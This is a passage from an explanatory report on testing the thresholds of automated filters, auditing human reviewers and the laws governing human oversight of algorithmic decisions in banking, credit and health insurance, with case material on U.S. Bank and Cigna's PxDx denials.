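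To find out whether a threshold is slightly too high, a bank can use below-the-line testing, in which it temporarily lowers the threshold and analysts review the additional alerts. This takes fewer reviews than a random sample, in which most items would have very low scores. If many of the additional alerts deserve a report, the bank should consider lowering the threshold permanently. Deloitte also describes above-the-line testing, in which the bank checks what it would miss if it raised the threshold. This takes less work because analysts have usually reviewed those alerts already.

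At U.S. Bank, one program ranked accounts by risk each month and sent only a fixed number to investigators. The bank also limited alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. From 2007 to April 2012, investigators reviewed samples of alerts that had just missed these rules' limits. In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that between 30% and 80% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The alerts U.S. Bank discarded were therefore far more likely to lead to a report than those reviewed by the 19 banks in the survey described earlier, which filed about one report for every 25 alerts.

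A bank can't use such a figure to estimate its overall elusion rate, because items just below the threshold are much more likely to be relevant than those far below it. The test is also unlikely to find a new kind of laundering that the software scores near zero. The bank therefore also needs random samples from the whole discard pile, even if most of them turn up nothing.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

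The tests described so far check a threshold the firm has already chosen. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method of the same name, which chooses a threshold so that the expected error stays at or below a level set in advance.

The firm starts with *n* past cases whose correct answers it knows. It picks the largest loss it could suffer on one case, *B*, and the average loss it will tolerate, *α*. A setting *λ* controls how cautious the filter is, with a higher *λ* meaning a lower threshold and more flags. If *R*(*λ*) is the average loss on the past cases, the firm uses the smallest *λ* for which

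[*n* / (*n* + 1)] × *R*(*λ*) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The second term allows for the next case being as bad as possible. With this *λ*, the expected loss on the next case is at most *α*.

Suppose the bank has 99 messages it knows are relevant. It counts a loss of 1 for each message the filter misses and 0 for each one it flags, and tolerates a 10% miss rate. The condition becomes (misses + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.1, so the bank chooses the highest threshold that misses no more than nine of the 99. To meet a 1% tolerance, the filter would have to catch all 99. With fewer than 99 known relevant messages, no threshold could meet the 1% condition, and the filter would have to flag everything.

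Conformal risk control needs fewer cases than the rule of three because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions, so a bank with an unlucky set of 99 cases may end up with a miss rate above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in images of the gut, using 1,000 images to set the threshold and a 10% tolerance for missed pixels. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the software missed an average of 9.87% of the relevant pixels, which met the tolerance, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual results must have exceeded it.

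The method assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix in no particular order. If they do not, the guarantee weakens to

expected loss ≤ *α* + *B* × (sum of the distances between each past case's distribution and the next case's)

Distance here means the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the distance is only 0.001 for each of the bank's 99 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 10% to 19.9%. The true rate may be much lower, but the bank can no longer rule out a rate nearly twice its tolerance.

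A bank that knows how its mix of customers has changed can correct for the change by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This correction doesn't help if launderers change their methods. They may even do so in response to the threshold itself. Deloitte notes that criminals who learn a bank's limit can keep their deposits below it.

The choice of past cases can also undermine the guarantee. If all 99 messages came from the bank's old review queue, they exclude any that the old filter missed, and the new threshold will look safer than it is. A random sample would avoid this, but it would have to be very large because relevant messages are rare.

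The original method also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. The filter's own misses meet this requirement, but the misses that remain after human review may not, since a longer queue can make experts overlook more. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail almost completely when the requirement is not met. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantees to such losses, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses a similar problem for systems that choose actions.

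### A control chart for overrides

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to help manufacturers of telephone equipment tell ordinary variation from a real change. A bank can use one for its override rate. If *p* is the average rate and reviewers decide *n* cases a week, the usual limits are

*p* ± 3 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With an average override rate of 8% and 400 cases a week, the limits are about 3.9% and 12.1%, or 16 and 48 overrides. If nothing has changed, the weekly rate will fall outside them in about three weeks in a thousand.

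Suppose reviewers override only 12 recommendations one week, or 3%. That could mean reviewers are approving recommendations without properly checking them, the software has improved, or the week's cases were easy. The bank can investigate by checking how long reviewers spent on each case and having someone else judge a sample of the approvals. An override rate above the upper limit could mean the software has developed a fault or new reviewers don't understand it.

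The chart works poorly for one reviewer who handles 40 cases a week, because the formula gives a lower limit below zero, and she could approve everything without crossing it. The bank would have to combine about three weeks of her cases before zero overrides counted as unusual.

The chart can also miss a slow decline. If the override rate slides from 8% to 5% over a year, it never crosses the lower limit. Many firms therefore also investigate when eight weeks in a row fall below the average, which happens by chance only once in 256 sets of eight weeks. Because the average comes from the bank's own past, a team that has always rubber-stamped the AI's flags will look normal. The bank needs another way to find out whether its usual override rate reflects good decisions.

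### Checking the reviewers

One way to check for errors is to have a second person decide the same case. That person should not know the first decision, according to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026), a review of tests in forensic firearms work. The review describes a European study in which the odds that two examiners disagreed were five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, uninformed ones would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

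The study used real cases whose correct answers no one knew, so it could not show whether examiners were more accurate when they hadn't seen the first answer. But it suggests that much of the agreement in ordinary second reviews comes from knowing that answer, so a bank should hide the software's recommendation from the second reviewer. Even careful reviewers will still disagree sometimes, since professionals often judge the same documents differently.

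A bank can also plant cases with known answers in the review queue. The Houston Forensic Science Center does this in several departments, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019). The center first studied how real evidence arrives in each department so that its planted cases would look genuine.

Analysts behave differently when they know that a case is a test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* reports anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work to concentrate on test samples. Announced tests may also be too easy. Scurich and Albright report that the president of a leading supplier of forensic tests acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Firearms examiners usually have error rates of 1% or less on that supplier's tests, but one test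 in 2023 included three nonmatching bullets that were hard to rule out, and 19.2% of the answers about them were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match.

Even planted cases that reviewers don't expect can be easier to catch than real ones. Airport security systems add images of guns and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain if they miss too many of these images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of them. But 51 screeners who rated a sample judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images added to loose items in a tray. The 88% may therefore partly reflect how well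 screeners recognise fakes. The study did not measure how many real weapons the screeners would catch.

The best direct comparison of planted and real errors tested AI reviewers. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave five language models 100 pieces of code with planted bugs and 50 changes in which programmers had fixed real bugs. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones.

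Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the two sets. The changes with planted bugs had a median length of five lines, compared with 117 for the real ones. The researchers also created the answer key for the real bugs automatically from the lines that programmers had changed, and some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the bug. On another test, which used real changes and comments that people had selected, the same model scored 0.364, still less than half its score on planted bugs. Both comparisons suggest that tests with planted bugs overstate the model's performance, but the size of the overstatement is uncertain.

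The catch rate also depends on the type of planted error. In Lijo's experiment, some briefs contained another company's figure, so the same number appeared twice. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other types.

A firm should therefore assume that its reviewers catch a smaller share of real problems than of planted ones. Planted cases are more useful for spotting change. If a team's catch rate falls from 88% to 70% on cases of similar difficulty, something has probably gone wrong. But a small test proves little, since a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted cases could still miss nearly 14% of similar cases in the long run. The firm can make the test harder by planting disguised copies of real cases that it once missed. It must remove every planted case before anyone reports it to the authorities as real.

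### What to do when a result breaks a limit

The right response depends on where the errors are.

| What the check found | First response |
|---|---|
| Many relevant items just below the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| Relevant items scattered among low scores | Have people read more unflagged items while developers fix or retrain the filter |
| Override rate below its control limit | Have a second person judge some of the approvals without seeing the first decision |
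| Missing data or wrong scores | Suspend automatic decisions and use a backup procedure |

Lowering the threshold helps only if the firm has people to read the extra alerts. If relevant items are scattered among low scores, a slightly lower threshold will add a lot of work but find few of them. The firm may then need a different model or a new rule, and people will have to read a larger sample until it is ready.

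If software normally closes 930 of every 1,000 alerts, suspending it sends all 930 back to analysts. A firm with no plan for handling them will be tempted to keep a faulty system running. A firm could limit the disruption by suspending the software only for the affected type of case, or by letting it rank alerts while people make every decision.

The firm also has to deal with past mistakes, because lowering a threshold does not catch the messages it has already missed. After an agreement with its regulator in 2015, U.S. Bank used its improved procedures to recheck transactions from several past periods. It found 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports on transactions worth about $719 million. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that these searches did not cover the whole period of the failures. A consultant also examined a rule that blocked a second alert on the same account within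 90 days, whatever the outcome of the first. For just three of the bank's alert rules, this block may have suppressed as many as 6,000 alerts worth investigating in 2013 alone.

Managers should agree on how to respond to results before they see any, when they have less reason to explain away a bad result. Jaundoo recommends a written procedure that specifies which events trigger a review of the thresholds, how the bank will test above and below them, and who is responsible. He also advises testing every change before it goes live. Otherwise, a new threshold could fix one rule but break another that relies on the first rule's alerts.

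### Who may change a limit

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to clear a backlog. Suppose the bank's experts can read 5,000 of the 20,880 messages in their queue. If a manager raises the threshold until only 5,000 remain, the monthly report no longer shows a backlog, but any relevant messages among the other 15,880 are dropped from the queue. If the manager leaves the threshold alone, the experts can still start with the most important messages, and the directors can see how many are waiting.

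U.S. Bank based its alert limits on the size of its staff. According to the Department of Justice, it cut the number of alerts from its ranking program from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. By 2007, an employee had noted that staffing alone increasingly determined how many alerts employees worked. In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. The regulator had repeatedly warned it against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

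The bank stopped its below-the-line tests when they showed what it was missing. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), which summarised the settlement, reports that the bank lacked the resources to investigate more alerts. The Department of Justice alleges that the bank gave a false reason internally. In 2013, staff prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert limits among the bank's weaknesses, but the compliance chief removed the references to the limits.

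No one independent checked the monitoring software either. The employee who managed it wrote the assessments himself and asked a colleague to sign them, assuring him that signing did not mean he had validated anything.

A firm can separate the people who set a limit from those who benefit when it is loose. The head of a review team might propose a higher threshold, but someone who is not responsible for the team's budget or backlog should approve it. The request should include the latest test results and an estimate of how many more relevant items the filter will miss. If the reason is a temporary staff shortage, the change should expire on a fixed date. Anyone should be able to lower a threshold quickly in an emergency, although the firm still needs to check that its reviewers can handle the extra work.

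The people who run the tests also need some independence. Deloitte warns that a wish to keep costs down can influence how analysts judge the additional alerts in a below-the-line test. An analyst who knows that five more reports will double her team's workload has a reason to find fewer. The bank could mix the test alerts with ordinary ones so that she can't tell them apart, and it could report the results directly to its directors.

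FinCEN fined U.S. Bank $185 million in 2018 and later penalised one of its executives. In announcing the second penalty, FinCEN's director said subordinates and regulators had warned the executive that limiting the number of alerts was dangerous.

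## What laws and supervisors require of the person who decides

The Treasury could penalise U.S. Bank's executive because the Bank Secrecy Act's penalties apply to directors, officers and employees who wilfully break it, as well as to the bank. The Act does not, however, require a person to read any particular alert. Some laws only require a firm to name a responsible officer, while others forbid software from making one kind of decision. Laws also differ in what counts as real human involvement and in who is liable when it is missing.

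### Data protection and the people a filter rejects

In the EU, the main general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job usually has such effects.

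A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee click "approve". Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so that the review is more than a token gesture.

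The article also applies to items that no one reads, if discarding them harms somebody. Suppose an employer's software scores 1,000 job applications, passes 100 to a recruiter and rejects the other 900. Software alone has decided those 900, however carefully the recruiter reads the 100. By contrast, money launderers whom a bank's filter misses benefit from the error and have no reason to complain, so data protection law gives the bank little incentive to find them.

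### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay and sells them to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. It described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

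The court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making a decision, because the customer could then question only the bank, which often doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The ruling makes the agency answerable too. It probably doesn't apply to a vendor that only licenses software, because a lender that runs the software itself produces the score.

The court set no percentage for how often lenders must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. Its test is how much lenders rely on the score, so if a lender's officers override only 1% of recommendations, the score may count as the decision even if the software is excellent. To show otherwise, the lender would need evidence that its officers look at other information and that this information changes outcomes. Notes like those of the Chinese loan officers described earlier would help.

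In a second case, decided in February 2025, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had affected the decision and how. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough. Without such an explanation, the right to contest a decision would be hard to use.

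Firms that break Article 22 face fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation. The organisation is liable for both, not the employee who made the decision.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so through regulations.

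The test puts into statute what European authorities had written in guidelines. The larger change is that British firms that fail the test generally no longer need one of the EU's three exceptions to automate a decision, unless it uses sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In many cases, no person has to be involved until a customer objects.

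This arrangement would save a lot of reviewing time, but it relies on customers to find the errors. Someone who doesn't know the software confused her with another borrower may assume she was a poor risk.

### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers the software as well as the decision. It imposes duties on both the firm that develops a system (the provider) and the firm that uses it (the deployer), with the strictest duties applying to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

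None of this requires a person to approve each output. Article 14 would allow a bank to let high-risk software decide loan applications while an employee monitors it, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply. The AI Act comes closest to requiring a strict human in the loop for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

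Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is rare in legislation. Its only requirement about that bias is that the provider enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Trained physicians in the experiments still followed a model's errors, so awareness may not help much. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

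The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A reviewer who is allowed to override the software but has only 40 seconds per case arguably lacks support, though the article does not mention time. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and tell people when the system has helped to make decisions about them. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

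Deployers must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer that wants to know whether its recruiters' overrides led to better hires will often need to keep the logs longer.

A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not fine the individual overseer.

### Which filters count as high-risk

Much of the software covered in this report falls outside these duties. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applicants and software that scores individuals' credit. The credit-scoring entry has an exception for fraud detection, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The entry for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance has no such exception, according to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, unless the fraud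 detection is really a separate system. The list does not mention money-laundering monitoring by banks or document review by lawyers.

A separate EU regulation on money laundering, which applies from July 2027, fills part of that gap. Article 76 allows banks to use AI to check customers but requires "meaningful human intervention" in a decision to refuse or drop a customer. It does not require this for closing an alert.

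The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts software on the Annex III list from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions, and meets one of four conditions. One condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, and another is that it only prepares for a human assessment. A vendor might argue that every filter meets the second of these because an expert reads the items it flags.

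The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 leave little room for that argument. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) goes through their examples, which suggest the following:

| What the software does | Can the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Finds duplicates or sorts documents into fixed categories | Yes |
| Indexes and searches files before a person assesses them | Yes |
| Points out contradictions in work that a person has finished | Yes, if correcting them doesn't change anyone's rights or position |
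| Ranks or scores items as more or less useful for a human assessment | No, this is more than a procedural task |
| Recommends an outcome for a case | Probably not |

The exemption never covers software that profiles people, so a filter that scores loan applicants would be ineligible for that reason too. A vendor also cannot qualify by splitting one system into several parts that each look minor, because the guidelines treat parts that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

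Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, because it cannot change what the system is for. This seems right, because if a human signature were enough, the firms with the most nominal reviewers would gain the most, and they would also escape the duty to give those reviewers training and authority. The kind of involvement can still be evidence that a tool's task is only preparatory.

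These readings are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that providers now have to supply less information.

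### A later start for the high-risk duties

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days before then, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private lender that buys credit-scoring software in 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for years without an overseer who meets the requirements of Article 26. This also gives the lender a reason to delay improvements.

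The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to every firm that provides or uses AI, whatever the risk. Firms previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This puts an employer in a safer legal position than before if its reviewers complete a course but learn nothing from it.

### Guidance for US banks on testing their models

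US banking supervisors concentrate on whether a bank tests its models. From 2011 their main guidance was the letter SR 11-7. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter also replaces a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

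The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The U.S. Bank employee who signed a colleague's assessment of the monitoring software did not meaningfully meet any of these conditions. But effective challenge is a check on the model as a whole, and the guidance doesn't describe how an analyst should review an alert.

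Supervisors also expect banks to compare a model's outputs with what later happened. If the errors persistently fall outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Each bank chooses its own thresholds, so the guidance would not by itself stop a bank from tolerating a 40% miss rate. The guidance also recommends this comparison when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement. Bank of America's 20-point threshold, set by "stakeholder judgment", would have been a good candidate for it.

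The guidance leaves out much of the software that banks use to flag customers. It defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes fixed rules not based on such theory. The rule that flagged the restaurateur for depositing $30,000 within 15 days is probably too simple to count as a model. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover the FIS agent that gathers evidence and recommends an outcome. It would cover a trained classifier that scores payments. For tools outside the guidance, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adds in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

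Supervisors cannot enforce SR 26-2 directly either. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote preserves supervisors' power to act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Regulators can therefore still use other rules, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, to punish a bank that ignores the guidance. One lesson The Legal 500 draws from Bank of America's penalty is that banks should set an objective tolerance for missed cases, which Bank of America lacked for most of the period.

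### Signing for the whole programme

Part 504 of the New York State financial regulator's rules took effect in 2017 and covers banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters, among others. Each firm must test its monitoring programme from end to end, including the input data, rules and thresholds. Its written procedures must identify who decides which alerts lead to a report and how they document the decision. Every April, the board or a senior officer must certify that the programme complies.

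The people who sign under Part 504 usually review no alerts, but they answer for the thresholds, the data and the staffing. Most of the other rules in this section concern the person who reviews the flagged cases.

In *Validating AML Models Under the NYDFS Part 504 AML Requirement* (Pleune, 2018), a consultant warns that certification exposes directors and senior officers to a higher risk of personal liability, though the rule contains no criminal penalties. A firm that finds a weakness can document it and its plan to fix it. This is sensible, because an officer who could certify only a perfect system would have a reason not to look for faults. But signing can become as routine as an analyst's click, and the rule sets no minimum recall.

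FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, published in April 2026, proposes to "fundamentally reform" the federal requirements for these programmes. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, each bank would have to name a compliance officer, based in the United States, who is responsible for the programme and its daily operation, though staff abroad could still do some of the work.

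If a bank had set up a proper programme, FinCEN and the banking agencies would generally act against it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry out the programme. A monitoring system that failed to capture large volumes of transactions could be such a failure, so U.S. Bank's missing Western Union transfers might still have led to a penalty. FinCEN would also count effective use of AI in a bank's favour when deciding whether to act, but the bank would need evidence of its filter's results to show that the use was effective.

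The proposal was still not final on 30 November 2026, when WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* described it as a proposed rule. The consultancy BDO reports that FinCEN has given no target date for a final rule and that banks would have about 12 months to comply once it is issued.

### Denials that only a clinician may make

Some US state laws on health insurance go further and specify the profession of the person who must decide. Insurers review requests for treatment to judge whether the treatment is medically necessary, and software can do much of this review.

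Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

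Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer denies a claim or a request for prior approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which would include software.

In practice, both laws let software approve treatment on its own but require a person to make any denial. This makes sense because a wrong denial may harm the patient's health, whereas the insurer loses only money on a wrong approval.

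Compliance with California's wording is easier to check, because an auditor can see from the insurer's logs whether the physician opened the medical history before signing. Proving that a medical director relied "solely" on a recommendation is much harder, because one glance at the file might be enough to rebut the claim. Neither law sets a minimum time for review. A physician who signs 300 denials in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which may be enough for a duplicate request and far too little for a disputed cancer treatment.

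California also bars the software from basing its determination solely on data about groups of patients, allows state regulators to inspect it, and requires the insurer to review its performance and outcomes periodically. These requirements matter because the software still selects which cases reach the physician as likely denials and may generate the summary that the physician reads first.

Responsibility falls mainly on the insurer. A California health plan can commit a crime by wilfully breaking the rules, and regulators can impose penalties. But neither law applies to the self-funded plans that cover most Americans with employer insurance, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating those plans.

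### Green's objection to oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials could reject its advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. All assumed that people can supervise an algorithm well enough to prevent harm.

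Green first argues that people mostly can't do what the rules require of them. He draws on experiments like those described earlier, in which reviewers followed wrong advice or overrode good advice.

His second claim is that when a law assumes they can, its requirement for oversight makes an unreliable or unfair tool look safe enough to adopt, because the agency can point to the official who makes the final decision. When the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official for not stopping it. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish had called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

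Green would therefore require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case for using it. If the agency could not show that its reviewers catch errors, it could not cite them as a safeguard.

Some of the field evidence is more favorable to reviewers than Green's first claim. The Allegheny call workers and, probably, the Colorado social workers improved on their software's scores, which suggests that "people cannot oversee algorithms" is too broad a conclusion. But both groups had information the software lacked, so their success doesn't justify mandating review by people who have only the information the software had.

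In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. A person can hear someone out, explain a decision, take responsibility for it or slow the process down. A patient who has been refused treatment may reasonably want a physician to have considered her case, even if the physician is no more accurate than the software. Crootof and her colleagues also criticise laws that add a human without deciding what that human is for. A physician who is there to show the patient respect needs time to talk to her, and one who is there to catch software errors needs to know where the software tends to fail.

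Others accept much of the diagnosis and want better mandates. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that rules should assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and should build in checks on them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, proposes four conditions for an overseer: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and intentions that fit the role. The EU AI Act deals fairly well with the first two conditions but much less well with the last two, such as when a reviewer is tired or has a bonus that depends on clearing the queue.

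Green was writing about governments, and his remedy is harder to apply to firms because they don't normally ask the public before buying software. The nearest equivalent is a regulator that demands test results. Part 504 and the California statute require firms to test or review the software as well as to assign people, so they are less open to his criticism than a rule that requires only a human decision. But neither requires a firm to show how many of the software's mistakes its reviewers catch.

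Whether the person who decides is personally penalised depends on the legal system. The GDPR and the EU AI Act fine organisations, so an overseer in Europe is more likely to lose her job than to pay a penalty. A British nominated officer who fails to report a suspicion can be prosecuted, and an American compliance officer can be fined personally. It can be fair to hold an officer responsible for ignoring a warning, but it is much harder to justify blaming her for a payment that was never flagged because it fell below a threshold someone else had set.

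## Court cases and investigations into how decisions were reviewed

Elish developed her argument about blame by studying accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame went to the operators. Elish argues that when people and automated systems share control, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little power over the outcome. She calls such operators a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology at their own expense.

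If she is right, we would expect the doctor who signs an insurer's denials, or the analyst who closes a bank's alerts, to be blamed when those decisions turn out badly. Four recent US cases allow a rough test of this, though only the case against TD Bank has produced a final result.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which relies on a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses that justify each. If a patient's diagnosis doesn't match the test on the bill, the software marks the claim for denial.

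In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that internal documents showed Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called this description incorrect and said the system was meant to speed up payment of routine claims.

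Processing an ordinary denial could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests, so it had often just paid for the tests. PxDx made small claims worth denying by cutting the cost of review to almost nothing. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would mean denying 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so it would rarely have to look at a denied claim again.

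At least one of the denials was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. We can't tell from this case how many of the other denials were wrong, and many may have been correct, since a list of codes can be a good rule even if nobody reads the file.

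Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, saying their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it kept this promise because its medical directors controlled PxDx. In March 2025 the judge, Dale Drozd, rejected that reading of the plans. He wrote that they did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). At this stage of a case, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd ruled on what the plans meant but did not decide what the doctors had done. He allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests, but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, according to Courthouse News, the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled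 them to the money.

Patients may also struggle to prove how an insurer reached its decision. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that Cigna had not used PxDx for three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that Cigna sent a particular letter with every PxDx denial and had not sent it to these three. The three suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence.

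In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary but denied that it was an "algorithm". Cigna has also said that PxDx does not use AI, which is plausible because matching codes against a list doesn't require it. But a doctor can approve the output of a simple list without thinking just as easily as the output of a language model.

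By August 2026 only two of the named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. The court had not found Cigna liable. The plaintiffs are suing Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed the denials. For now, a patient whose claim is wrongly denied pays the bill unless she appeals and wins.

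### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

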